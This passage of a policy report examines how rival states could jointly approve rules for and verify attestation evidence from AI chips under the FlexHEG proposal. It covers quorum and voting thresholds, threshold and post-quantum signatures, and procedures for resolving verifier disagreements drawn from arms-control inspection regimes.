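*Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's series on FlexHEG (2025) discusses how states might approve the rules that the proposed processor enforces. In the basic version, the public keys of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, are put into the processor during assembly. All the approvers must sign any new set of rules. This makes it hard for one group to use the system for its own political ends. It also makes changes slow, and new restrictions can only be as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will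 accept. Smaller states could share one approver's seat so that they have a stake in the system.

If every verifier had to accept a chip's evidence, the strictest verifier would set the standard. Unanimity has the opposite effect on new restrictions, where the most permissive state sets the limit because any approver can block a restriction. A state that is happy with vetoes over new restrictions may therefore dislike vetoes over verdicts on evidence, especially if it has many chips.

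Aarne and Petrie's alternative is k-of-n voting, in which states, and perhaps even large multinational companies, could have different numbers of votes. They worry that a coalition with enough votes could collude to slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses, or to press a leading AI developer's state to share its technology. They therefore expect every major state to negotiate for enough votes to block new rules, which would bring back vetoes. (Blocking takes n − k + 1 votes, not n − k as the paper has it. With five votes and k = 4, a single refusal still leaves four acceptances.) However, they note that the ability to outvote one state could help prevent it from gaining too much power. States might agree to this if none of them knew who would be on the losing side.

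Vetoes seem harder to justify for votes on evidence than for votes on new rules, because only votes on evidence can be refuted by repeating a check. A coalition could reject A's good chips out of spite, but C and N could repeat the check and show that the rejection was wrong.

The FlexHEG series also describes a use for k = 1. A chip might need a signed operating licence to keep running, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. All of these states would then have to refuse before a chip was disabled. This rule is right if the main fear is that a government will unfairly switch off chips. When verifiers appraise evidence, the main fear is a false acceptance, and a one-of-five rule would let A approve everything it owned.

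Aarne and Petrie also want to use licences against a state that claims to have lost some of its chips but may be hiding them. The other states would worry less if they could be sure that nobody was licensing the missing chips. The same weakness limits this use, because if any one state's licence is enough, A could keep licensing its own "lost" chips. This use needs a higher threshold, or at least a rule that A's licence does not count for chips it has reported missing.

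### Changing the quorum itself

The parties to an agreement that lasts for decades will probably need to replace verifiers, admit new ones and adjust k. If the relying party is a treaty body, its members can make these changes by amending the treaty. The changes are harder to make if the chip itself counts the signatures, because the quorum rule is then part of its firmware.

*Part II* of the same series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives pseudocode for such a chip. The chip holds a list of authorised signers and a value for k, and it installs an update if it finds valid signatures from k different signers on the list. An update can change the list or k for later updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different changes could need different majorities, such as a supermajority to revise the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a parameter within a set range.

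Changes to the quorum should need at least as many votes as ordinary verdicts. If a verdict took four votes and a change took three, three verifiers could lower k to three and then accept whatever they liked. Changes should also need no more than n − f votes, or the captured verifiers could block their own removal. Unanimity would be worst, since a single captured verifier could then do so. With five verifiers, one of them captured, and a three-vote threshold for verdicts, changes could take three or four votes. Four seems better, because with three, A, C and N could expel B for good.

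Even a sensible rule can weaken if it sets the threshold as a fraction, because removing a verifier can lower the number of votes required. Suppose that changes need two-thirds of the verifiers, which is four of five, and that someone steals D's signing key. A, B, C and N vote to remove D. Changes now need only three of the remaining four votes, so A, C and N can remove B, which they could not do before. B should therefore agree to remove D, its ally, only if a replacement from their bloc joins in the same vote.

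Dalrymple's talk *flexHEG* (2025) sets out several requirements for changing the rules on this kind of hardware. A chip's owner should be able to see every policy that limits the chip's use. The chip should be able to receive new policies quickly, perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an emergency. The rules for approving policies should also be open to change, with "a quorum to change the quorum". A scheme could then begin with one state or a few and become more multilateral without new hardware. An update should also be able to rule out certain future policies irreversibly, so that states can make credible promises.

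Starting with one state and adding others later has the advantage of not requiring a treaty before the first chip leaves the factory. But A would hold the only vote at the start, and B would have to rely on A to give up control later. A could reduce this reliance by installing an irreversible rule that no future quorum can fall below three or leave out B. B could inspect the rule before accepting any chip.

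Aarne and Petrie warn that limits on future rules are technically difficult, and that favouring a particular state is hard to define precisely. A minimum number of signatures is much easier to define than fairness, but fixed requirements can still cause problems. A permanent seat for B, for example, remains after B leaves the agreement or loses its key. Letting k rise but never fall would also be unwise, since repeated increases could end in requiring every verifier to accept.

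If chips can install a new policy within ten minutes, they could also install a new list of signers before anyone left off the list has time to object. States might reserve fast updates for emergencies and require several weeks' notice for a change to the quorum. They would also want to know about secret changes. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves that a state approved an update, but proving that it did not approve one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key.

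### A quorum already in use on the web

The CA/Browser Forum (2026) sets the rules for a quorum that has operated since 2025. The Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements* describes it as a voluntary group of companies that issue website certificates and companies that make browsers and other software that relies on them. A certificate helps a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. Before issuing one, the certificate company checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by having the applicant place a random number on the website and then looking for it there.

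An attacker who can divert internet traffic near the certificate company can pass this check without controlling the site, because the company's request goes to the attacker's server. The company therefore has to repeat the check from other places, since diverting traffic on several distant routes at once is usually harder than diverting it on one. Under the rule, the company's first location is the primary perspective and the others are remote perspectives.

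The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* raise the number of remote perspectives in steps.

| From | Minimum remote perspectives | Effect of too many dissents |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | The company may still issue the certificate |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | The company must not issue it |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | The same, and agreeing perspectives must span two regions |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | The same |
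| 15 December 2026 | 5 | The same |

In December 2026 the minimum is therefore four remote perspectives until the 14th and five from the 15th. A company that uses two to five remote perspectives may ignore one that does not confirm the primary's finding, and a company that uses six or more may ignore two. From 15 December, the smallest permitted arrangement is the primary plus five remote perspectives, at least four of which must confirm the primary's finding.

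The remote perspectives must be at least 500 kilometres from the primary and from each other. Those that agree with the primary must also lie in the territories of at least two Regional Internet Registries, which allocate internet addresses in different parts of the world. This works much like a bloc rule, and it can accidentally give one perspective a veto. If a company puts four of its five remote perspectives in one region, the fifth must always agree, because the other four cover only one region. A three-and-two split avoids this, since any four then include both regions.

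Four remote perspectives must agree whether a company uses five or six, because one dissent is permitted with five and two with six. The sixth perspective therefore gives honest applicants more protection against a faulty connection, but an attacker who can choose which perspectives to deceive still needs to deceive only four, plus the primary.

States could borrow the gradual timetable. For the first six months, companies had to run the remote checks but could issue certificates whatever the result, which gave them time to find faults before a failed check had consequences. A treaty could begin with a period in which verifiers publish verdicts that nobody acts on. It could also set later increases in advance, so that members need not negotiate each one.

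The precedent is weaker in other respects. One certificate company chooses all the perspectives and is responsible for them, so they are several views from the same verifier, while A and B would be separate verifiers with opposing interests. The quorum protects an honest company from an attacker on the network, but it does not help if the company itself is dishonest.

The Forum also lets a company retry a failed check immediately and as often as it likes, provided it discards any confirmations from earlier attempts. Copying this rule would be risky for states. Under a three-of-five rule with the invented error rates above, bad evidence passes about once in 100,000 attempts. If the verifiers' errors were independent from one attempt to the next, a host state that submitted the same bad chip 1,000 times would have about a 1% chance of getting it accepted. A treaty should therefore limit retries,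 or at least require the operator to explain them.

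## Combining several verdicts into one signed result

Under a three-of-five rule, the relying party, such as a treaty body or a chip, has to confirm that three verifiers accepted the attestation. Each verifier can sign its own verdict and let the relying party count them, or the verifiers can jointly produce one signature that requires three of them to take part. Published specifications describe both methods for other purposes, so applying either to rival states' verdicts on AI chips is an inference.

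### Counting separate signatures

Petrie and Aarne wrote their k-of-n pseudocode for firmware updates. The chip does the following:

1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the new firmware.
2. It takes the next signature and reads the signer's name. It skips the signature if the name is not on its list or has already counted.
3. It checks the signature against that signer's public key and the firmware hash. If the signature is valid, the name counts.
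4. It accepts the firmware as soon as k names have counted, and refuses it if the signatures run out first.

Skipping repeated names prevents A from submitting its signature three times, and an invalid signature does no harm because the chip moves on to the next. But the algorithm counts names, not keys, so A would have two votes if its key were listed under two names. The list should therefore not contain the same key twice.

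The signers approve only a firmware hash, which is the same for every chip. A verdict on evidence concerns one chip at one time, so each verifier should instead sign the hash of a longer message:

m = H("attestation result", chip identity, evidence hash, nonce, policy version, verdict, expiry)

The label at the start prevents anyone from passing off a firmware approval as a verdict. The evidence hash, as before, ties all the verdicts to the same report. The result repeats the nonce from the report so that a relying party that never sees the report can match the result to the current challenge. The policy version lets the relying party ignore acceptances under rules that the treaty has since tightened. The expiry prevents A from passing a check in January, loading different firmware and showing the January result in June. The verdict needs its own field because a verifier may also sign rejections,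 whereas a signature on firmware always means approval.

The relying party would compare these fields with what it expects and then run the same loop, counting only acceptances. If the expiry times differ, the combined result should expire at the earliest one.

When the chip is the relying party, it needs a trustworthy clock to enforce the expiry. For operating licences, Petrie and Aarne suggest either a secure real-time clock or a counter of processor cycles. The counter measures use rather than time, so an operator could leave a chip idle and save its allowance for later. If attestation results expired by the same counter, leaving the chip idle would keep an old verdict valid.

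### Splitting one key among five verifiers

A threshold signature is made with a single private key that no verifier holds in full. Each verifier has a share, and any k shares are enough to sign. The shares are usually made with Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key in a polynomial and makes each share a point on it. For k = 3 the polynomial is quadratic, because it takes three points to determine a quadratic.

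In a toy example, all arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 matters. The key is 7, and the polynomial is

f(x) = 7 + 4x + x² (mod 17).

The key is f(0). A receives f(1) = 12, B receives f(2) = 2, C receives f(3) = 11, D receives f(4) = 5, and N receives f(5) = 1.

Any three verifiers can recover the key by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weight of participant i is the product of xⱼ/(xⱼ − xᵢ) over the other participants j. For A, B and C, the weights are 3, −3 and 1:

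3 × 12 − 3 × 2 + 1 × 11 = 41 ≡ 7 (mod 17).

B, D and N would use the weights 9, 12 and 14. Their weighted shares add up to 92, which also leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. Two verifiers' shares reveal nothing about the key, because each possible key from 0 to 16 fits exactly one suitable polynomial through their two points. Real schemes work the same way with a modulus of around 2²⁵² or more.

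If one party picked the polynomial and handed out the shares, it would know the key and could sign any verdict alone. Rival states would therefore want distributed key generation. In the standard approach, each verifier picks its own random polynomial and sends every other verifier the polynomial's value at the recipient's point. Each verifier then adds the values it received to its own, and the total is its share of the combined polynomial. If the five constant terms were 3, 9, 15, 10 and 4, their sum would be 41, so the key would again be 7, but no verifier would know it.

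The verifiers also publish commitments to their polynomials, so D can detect if A sends it a value that does not match A's commitments. The states would need a procedure for handling complaints about mismatched values, since D could be lying about what it received.

### Signing in two rounds

The verifiers can sign without reassembling the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies how. It was published as RFC 9591, which is an informational document rather than an internet standard. An appendix describes key generation by a trusted dealer, but the RFC only mentions distributed key generation and does not specify it.

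A coordinator first chooses at least k participants. In round one, each participant generates two secret numbers for one-time use and sends the coordinator a public commitment to each. In round two, the coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments. Each participant checks them, computes a signature share and returns it. The coordinator adds up the shares and checks the resulting signature. Leaving out some detail, participant i's share is

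zᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ · sᵢ · c,

where rᵢ comes from its one-time secrets, λᵢ is its Shamir weight, sᵢ is its key share, and c is a hash that depends on the message. The weighted key shares add up to the key s, so the signature shares add up to r + s · c, which is what a single signer with the whole key would have computed.

In the toy example, suppose c is 4 and the values of r for A, B and C are 2, 9 and 8. Their signature shares are 10, 2 and 1, which add up to 13. A single signer with the key 7 and r = 19 would get 19 + 7 × 4 = 47, which is also 13 modulo 17.

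Each participant uses two one-time secrets so that its signature share depends on the message and on everyone's commitments. This blocks a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes. Participants must delete the secrets after use, because reusing them can expose a key share. A verifier that restored its signing machine from a backup would have to make sure it didn't reuse secrets saved in the backup.

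FROST lets the application decide which messages a participant should sign, so B would join only after its own appraisal had accepted the chip. All participants must sign exactly the same message, so they have to agree on the policy version and expiry in advance, whereas verifiers who sign separately can each choose their own expiry.

The coordinator cannot forge a signature, but it chooses who takes part and could routinely leave out B. (The protocol can also run without a single coordinator.) If the coordinator picks A, B and C and B returns a malformed share, the attempt fails, even if D and N would have signed. The coordinator can check the shares one by one, identify B and start again with N. A participant that never answers also makes the attempt fail, but leaves no share to check, so the application has to detect it, for instance with a time limit. If two of the five verifiers are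 bad and the other three are honest and willing to sign, the coordinator needs at most three attempts, provided it drops an offender after each failure.

*Building a Verifiable Logical Clock for P2P Networks* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes a research precedent for this division of labour. In one version of the system, several validators each check an operation, and their threshold signature serves as the proof. The validators check the order of events in a network, so they have much less to dispute than states would.

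### Size, effort and replacing a member

The table compares the two methods for a three-of-five rule. Ed25519 is a common elliptic-curve signature scheme that FROST supports. ML-DSA is the main post-quantum signature standard of the US standards agency NIST, designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. The ML-DSA sizes in the table are for its middle security level.

| | Three separate signatures | One threshold signature |
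|---|---|---|
| Size with Ed25519 | 192 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Size with ML-DSA | About 9.9 KB | About 3.3 KB |
| Public keys to store | 5 | 1 |
| Signatures to check | 3 | 1 |
| Effect of one malformed contribution | None, if three others are valid | The attempt fails |
| Replacing a verifier | Every relying party needs a new list | The public key can stay the same |
| Shows who accepted | Yes | No |

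Signature size hardly matters to a treaty body. With 10,000 chips and one result per chip per day, separate ML-DSA signatures take up about 99 MB a day, compared with 33 MB for threshold signatures. A chip has less room, but the bigger advantage of threshold signatures there is simplicity, because a chip that can already check one manufacturer's signature could check a threshold signature without new code to count signatures.

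Separate signatures may be slightly better against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that disturbs a chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature, so that a bad signature passes. With three signatures, the attacker has more checks to disturb, but a single disturbance could still be enough if it hits the final comparison with k. Repeating important steps is a common defence with either method.

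If a verifier leaves, keeping the same public key avoids having to update the chips. For example, if another neutral body replaces N, the remaining verifiers can issue new shares of the same key from a new polynomial. However, the old shares still work with one another. If A and C kept theirs, they could combine them with N's old share and sign whatever they liked. Nobody can prove that they have deleted an old share, so rival states would probably prefer a new key, even though the chips would then need an update.

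Because the public key stays the same, three verifiers could also secretly issue shares to a different group, or rebuild the whole key and give it to A, and the chips would still accept the signatures. Three colluding verifiers can force an acceptance under either method, but with a rebuilt key A would no longer need the other two. Under the method with separate keys, the other two could also hand theirs to A, but the states could then replace those keys one at a time.

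### Showing which states accepted

Suppose one of A's chips passes in March, and in June an inspector discovers that it was running forbidden firmware when it passed. If the verifiers signed separately, the record might show that A, C and N accepted the chip. A plain threshold signature shows only that at least three of the five accepted it, so any of the five can deny having taken part, and B cannot use the signature to prove that it didn't.

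Adding the signers' names to the message does not fully solve this, because A, C and N could sign a message that names B. A FROST coordinator knows who took part and can keep their signature shares, but then everyone depends on the coordinator's records.

Some schemes produce a short signature that does identify the signers. In 2001, Micali, Ohta and Reyzin proposed accountable-subgroup multisignatures, in which each signer keeps its own key and any subgroup can make a joint signature. With five verifiers, the list of signers takes five bits. The relying party counts the signers, combines their public keys and verifies the joint signature in one check. Ethereum, a blockchain, uses a related scheme, with one bit for each possible signer. The relying party has to store all five public keys, so it needs an update whenever a verifier changes.

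Boneh and Komlo described a more private version in 2022, in which the public cannot tell who signed but the holder of a secret tracing key can. This might suit a verifier that would rule against an ally only in private. The states would have to agree on who holds the tracing key, and giving it to N would make N more powerful again.

States could also use both methods. Each verifier would post its own signed verdict to the shared log, and three of them would then make a threshold signature over a message that includes the hash of those verdicts. The chip would check the short threshold signature, and the treaty body would keep the individual signed verdicts for any dispute. Honest verifiers would have to check that the log contains three acceptances before joining the threshold signature.

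### Signatures for a long-lived chip

A chip may check verdicts for many years with an algorithm that its designers chose before it left the factory. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies are moving the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, up to the first half of 2027.

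FROST may be among the affected schemes. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. All five parameter sets in RFC 9591 use elliptic curves. Petrie and Aarne had already recommended quantum-resistant signatures for FlexHEG in April 2025, but their reason was future quantum computers, which they thought AI might bring sooner. The joint statement gives a reason to act that does not depend on when such computers arrive.

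If someone could compute private keys from public ones, they could forge all five verdicts, and raising k would not help. Old verdicts would also become doubtful, because nobody could distinguish a genuine signature from a later forgery. The shared log would help, since an entry dated before the break would remain credible.

A firmware update could move a chip to a new algorithm, but only if the chip checks the update with a scheme that is still secure. Otherwise an attacker could install their own list of signers first. The chip should therefore check updates with a post-quantum scheme from the start, even if everyday verdicts use a smaller, faster one. The update scheme should also be replaceable. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US National Security Agency wants system operators to build in the ability to switch algorithms.

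Post-quantum schemes may not last either. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that attacks module lattices, the kind of mathematical structure behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers, concludes that the attack is nowhere near practical. It would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. But the group expects improvements soon and recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each scheme quick to replace. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises existing users to do nothing for now but to prepare for a possible change of key size or algorithm, which the owner of a chip with a permanently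 fixed algorithm could not do.

A chip that combines two signature schemes should require a valid signature under both, so that a forger has to break both. If it accepts either one, a forger only has to break the weaker scheme.

If verifiers sign separately, they can also base their signatures on different kinds of mathematics as a precaution. If no more than k − 1 of them rely on the same kind, an attacker who breaks that kind cannot forge enough acceptances. A three-of-five rule would need at least three kinds, split two, two and one. NIST's finished post-quantum signature standards use only two, lattices and hash functions. Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round* lists further candidates from four kinds of mathematics, but these can fail too. One of the nine, HAWK, reached the third round after the second ended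 in May 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that by late July, researchers using an AI model had found an attack that significantly weakens it. For now, it would be safer for every verifier to sign with both ML-DSA and a hash-based scheme.

### Post-quantum threshold signatures in 2026

Separate ML-DSA signatures need no new cryptography, but a threshold version is much harder. An ML-DSA signer makes a candidate signature and discards it if certain numbers are too large, because releasing it could leak information about the key. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) gives a single signer's success rate as about 20–25% per attempt. One of the checks involves the private key, so verifiers that hold only shares of it must do that check together, which usually takes extra rounds of messages.

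The design in *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) moves this check to a preparatory stage. The table compares it with three others, using figures from the two papers.

| Design | Largest practical k | Signing rounds | Signature size | Works with ordinary ML-DSA checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-coefficient sharing | 6 | 3 | 3.3 KB | Yes |
| Ringtail | No fixed limit | 2 | 13 KB | No |
| Quorus | No fixed limit | 16–29 | 3.3 KB | Yes |
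| TALUS | No fixed limit | 1 or 2 | 3.3 KB | Yes |

Short-coefficient sharing has a limit of six, which is enough for five verifiers, so it may suit states better than it suits large organisations. TALUS needs fewer rounds, but its one-round version relies on a trusted enclave, which rival states would have to agree on. The two-round version requires n ≥ 2k − 1, so a threshold of three works with five verifiers, but a threshold of four needs at least seven.

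TALUS also limits each key to about 16,384 (2¹⁴) signatures, after which the group must create a new key pair. If the verifiers signed a daily result for each of 10,000 chips, they would reach the limit on the second day. They could avoid this by arranging the day's results in a hash tree and signing only the top hash. Each chip would get its own result and the 14 hashes (448 bytes) that connect it to the top hash. At one signature a day, the key would last almost 45 years.

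Kao and Chang also prove a limit for a wider class of designs. If a threshold scheme produces standard ML-DSA signatures and reveals a sum of the participants' random numbers, an attacker can recover the key after about 2³⁰ signatures at the middle security level. A key that signed a separate result for each of a million chips every day would reach that number in about three years. Quorus avoids the problem but needs more rounds.

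NIST has not standardised any post-quantum threshold signature, but it is collecting designs. In its *First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, published in January, NIST (2026) asks for specifications, working code and test results for public analysis, which may lead to recommendations later. By October, NIST had listed 60 preliminary proposals over three rounds. They include FROST, three threshold versions of ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS), hash-based schemes, and TORTL, which covers distributed key generation for both elliptic curves and ML-DSA. The Mithril, TALUS and TORTL teams reported patents or pending patents that may apply, which could matter for hardware that several states are supposed to build and inspect freely.

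In January, *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (Brandao, 2026) gave October as the month for full submissions. NIST later postponed confirming the deadlines until after the last preview talks, which ended on 13 October. States that wanted standard post-quantum signatures on verdicts in 2027 would therefore probably have to count separate signatures.

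## What happens when verifiers disagree

A quorum rule turns five verdicts into one decision, but it does not show why the verifiers disagreed. Suppose A, C and N accept one of A's chips while B and D reject it, so the chip passes under a three-of-five rule. B and D may have caught a violation that the others missed, or they may just be using last week's list of approved firmware. No group of states is known to have a procedure for telling these cases apart. The procedure below is an inference that draws on arms control treaties, laboratory practice and the rules that Aarne and Petrie proposed for FlexHEG firmware.

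### Where a split can come from

Honest verifiers can disagree because their reference data differ. If NVIDIA released new firmware on Monday, and verifier A downloaded the new reference values that day but verifier B waited until Wednesday, B would reject every updated chip until then. A verifier with an old revocation list makes the opposite mistake and accepts certificates that have since been revoked.

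Verifiers can also apply different policies to the same data. B might refuse firmware more than six months old while C accepts it for up to a year. NVIDIA's service can report a certificate's status as "unknown", which one verifier might treat as a failure and another as a pass. Nobody has made a mistake in either case, so more tests will not help and the states have to negotiate.

One verifier can also find evidence stale when the others don't. If D's connection fails for an hour, or its clock runs fast, D may reject a report that reached the other four in time.

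Software faults can also cause innocent disagreements, because two programs can read the same report differently. Petz and Alexander (2020) addressed part of this problem in *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols*. They wrote a compiler and a virtual machine for Copland, a language that specifies which measurements a computer takes and in what order, and used a proof assistant to verify that both follow the language's formal rules. The order matters because a long gap between measuring a virus checker and running it gives an attacker more time to tamper with it. Proofs like Petz and Alexander's could rule out some faults, but they would not prevent disagreements between verifiers that had loaded different reference values.

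The remaining causes are deliberate obstruction, in which a verifier gives a verdict it knows to be wrong, and real non-compliance. Non-compliance alone should not split honest verifiers, because they would all reject the chip. It produces a split when a verifier wrongly accepts the chip, as A might with its own, or when one verifier runs a check that the others skip. The reasons for the rejections therefore matter more than the count, and a three-to-two vote to accept does not mean that the chip is 60% likely to be compliant.

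### Narrowing down the cause

The verifiers could work through five steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Compare inputs.** Each verifier signs and shares hashes of the report it received, its reference values, its revocation list and its policy, together with the version of its software.
2. **Repeat with a new nonce.** The chip signs a fresh report, under a short deadline, and all five verifiers appraise it.
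3. **Exchange reason codes.** Each verifier that rejected the chip picks its reason from an agreed list, such as "certificate revoked" or "firmware measurement not in reference values".
4. **Reappraise.** All five verifiers run their software again on both reports, with one agreed set of reference values, one revocation list and one policy.
5. **Inspect.** If the dispute is still open, inspectors examine the chip itself.

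| Cause | Result that points to it |
|---|---|
| Different reference data | The hashes of the reference values or revocation lists differ |
| Different policies | Only the policy hashes differ |
| Stale evidence | The dissenter's code is "expired", and it accepts the fresh report |
| Software fault | One program gives a different answer from the same inputs, and its owner can find and fix the error |
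| Obstruction | The dissenter gives no code, or repeats one that the others can refute |
| Real non-compliance | The rejection survives reappraisal, or inspectors find tampering |

Most splits would probably end at the first step, within minutes and without an accusation. The later steps have some traps.

A pass on the second report does not cancel a failure on the first, because A could have restarted the chip with approved firmware in between. The verifiers should keep the first report, which the chip has signed, and appraise it again in step 4. If a chip regularly fails and then passes, inspectors should look at it even though its latest report is good.

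Reason codes let others check a rejection. If B's code is "measurement not in reference values", A, C and N can look for the measurement in the file. But B may not want to share its reason. For example, its intelligence service might know of a vulnerability in firmware version 7 that A has not found, and a code that named the vulnerability would reveal it. A treaty could let B request an inspection without disclosing its reason, instead of voting to reject, although this process would be slower.

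Step 4 nearly settles whether a verdict follows from the evidence, because anyone with the same inputs can repeat the appraisal. It does not show whether the agreed reference values are right, or whether a wrong verdict was deliberate, since a verifier that rejected a good chip on purpose can always blame a bug. A verifier that blames a bug should have to show it and supply a correction by a set date. A fault that affected only A's chips and came back after each correction would look deliberate.

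Physical inspection, by contrast, can reveal altered hardware, such as a tampered enclosure. It would be less reliable for determining what firmware a chip had been running, because an operator can restart the chip with different firmware in minutes, long before inspectors arrive.

### Who can order an inspection

Two arms control treaties handle disagreement in opposite ways. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and the council's discussions may not delay the inspectors. The inspection therefore goes ahead if a little over a quarter of the council doesn't vote.

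Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, an inspection needs at least 30 affirmative votes from the 51-member Executive Council. The council has 96 hours to decide (CTBTO, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 2023). The requesting state and the state to be inspected may join the discussion but may not vote. If both have seats on the council, 20 of the other 49 members can block the inspection by abstaining.

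| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a direct request for clarification | 10 days | 48 hours |
| If the council does not vote | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Possible cost of an abusive request | The requesting state may have to pay | It may have to pay, and may lose its right to request inspections or its council seat for a time |

Under the Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection needs approval to begin but then continues by default. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of approval, and they carry on unless a majority of all council members vote within 72 hours to stop them. They begin with less intrusive methods, such as visual observation and radiation measurements, and need separate approval to drill. States could adopt the same sequence for chips. Any verifier could start the digital steps on its own, but opening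 a chip would need a vote. Once an inspection had started, it would be hard to stop.

The voting thresholds do not transfer well to five verifiers. If A and B are the parties to the dispute, only C, D and N can vote. A threshold of 30 in 51 becomes three in five, so all three would have to approve an inspection, and A's ally C could block every one. Three-quarters of five rounds up to four, so under that rule the three voters could never stop an inspection. Letting each state demand a fixed number of inspections per year might be simpler than either rule.

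A right to inspect can also go unused. According to a leaflet from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, no challenge inspection had taken place by about 2014. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. Requesting one amounts to a public accusation, which is probably one reason states hold back. Chip inspectors could avoid this problem by also visiting a few randomly chosen chips every month, so that a visit alone would not imply suspicion.

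The Test-Ban Treaty also separates data from judgement. Its International Data Centre collects measurements from monitoring stations and gives them to every member. The centre publishes bulletins that screen out events consistent with natural causes or non-nuclear explosions, and it scores how well each event meets the screening criteria. But the CTBTO's text leaves "final judgements" about any event to the member states. A state can also ask the centre to apply the state's own criteria to the same data, and the result counts as the state's product.

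For chips, N could run a similar service that distributed every report with one dated set of reference values. That would remove the most common cause of disagreement without giving N any power over the verdict. B and C could still apply different policies, but everyone would know that policy was the cause of any disagreement. The states would still need a quorum rule, because the service would not produce a common verdict.

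### When two laboratories differ

If inspectors removed a chip, a laboratory would have to examine it, and laboratories can disagree too. The OPCW sends chemical samples that leave the site to at least two designated laboratories, according to its leaflet *Sampling and Analysis*. The Test-Ban Treaty also requires at least two. Its secretariat compiles the results, invites the inspected state to comment, and sends everything to the council and the members with details of the methods. Neither the treaty nor the leaflet gives a rule for deciding between conflicting results.

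Verifiers could disagree if one of them searched an attestation report more thoroughly than the policy required, so the policy should list the checks that count. A small conflict of this kind arose in OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003). Laboratories in South Africa, Britain and the United States each received three vials that looked the same: the real sample, a control with a known chemical added, and a blank. All three identified the control correctly, found nothing in the blank and reported the same chemical in the sample. One also reported a second chemical after concentrating the sample. The OPCW still described the results as consistent. The lower limit for reporting was 1 to 10 parts per million, and the extra chemical may have been present only in traces.

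A public-health network whose laboratories identify types of pneumococcus, a bacterium, and compare their results has a fuller procedure. *External Quality Assurance for Laboratory Identification and Capsular Typing of Streptococcus pneumoniae* describes how a laboratory with a discrepant result first repeats its own analysis. If the conflict remains, the laboratory that supplied the sample sends it again and both analyse it. They then discuss the results and try to agree, taking account of what most laboratories found. They can also ask an outside laboratory to help. This order is close to that of the five steps above. But these laboratories all want the right answer, and the supplying laboratory picks the outside one. Rival states would have to name the outside laboratory before any dispute began.

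Unlike a chemical sample, which can degrade in storage, a chip's signed report does not degrade, and all five verifiers can have perfect copies. The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) warns that a later analysis can miss a chemical that was present only in traces, and recommends analysing samples as soon as possible. The chip itself is harder to share than a chemical sample. OPCW inspectors split a sample into eight portions, give one to the inspected state and set five aside for off-site analysis, but they could not split a chip this way. If B's laboratory cuts a chip open and reports a hidden circuit, no other laboratory can repeat the test on that chip. Inspectors should therefore leave destructive tests until last, have every side present, and take several chips from the same batch.

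The control and the blank are worth copying. N could operate a few test chips, some of them deliberately non-compliant, and put them on the register under ordinary identities. If a verifier accepted a non-compliant chip or rejected a compliant one, that would reveal a fault or a bias. The OPCW tests its designated laboratories every year, and a laboratory that misidentifies a chemical loses its designation, according to *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification*. A government's verifier would be harder to suspend under a treaty than a laboratory, but its scores could be published.

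Agreement between laboratories does not always end a political dispute. In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and two other people in Salisbury, England. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) reports that two laboratories designated by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found the agent in samples from the victims and another two found it in samples from the environment, confirming Britain's result. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then publicly named one of the laboratories, although the OPCW keeps their identities confidential. CTV News' *OPCW chief rejects Russia claim of 2nd Salisbury nerve agent* reports that Lavrov cited confidential information that the laboratory had found a different agent, BZ, which NATO countries had once held. The head of the OPCW rejected the claim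 and explained that a BZ precursor had been in the control sample, which the OPCW had prepared as a quality check.

N's test chips could cause the same trouble if A presented a deliberate failure as proof that the verifiers were unreliable. N could prevent this by posting a hash of the list of test chips to the shared log in advance and revealing the list later.

### Error, malice and deniability

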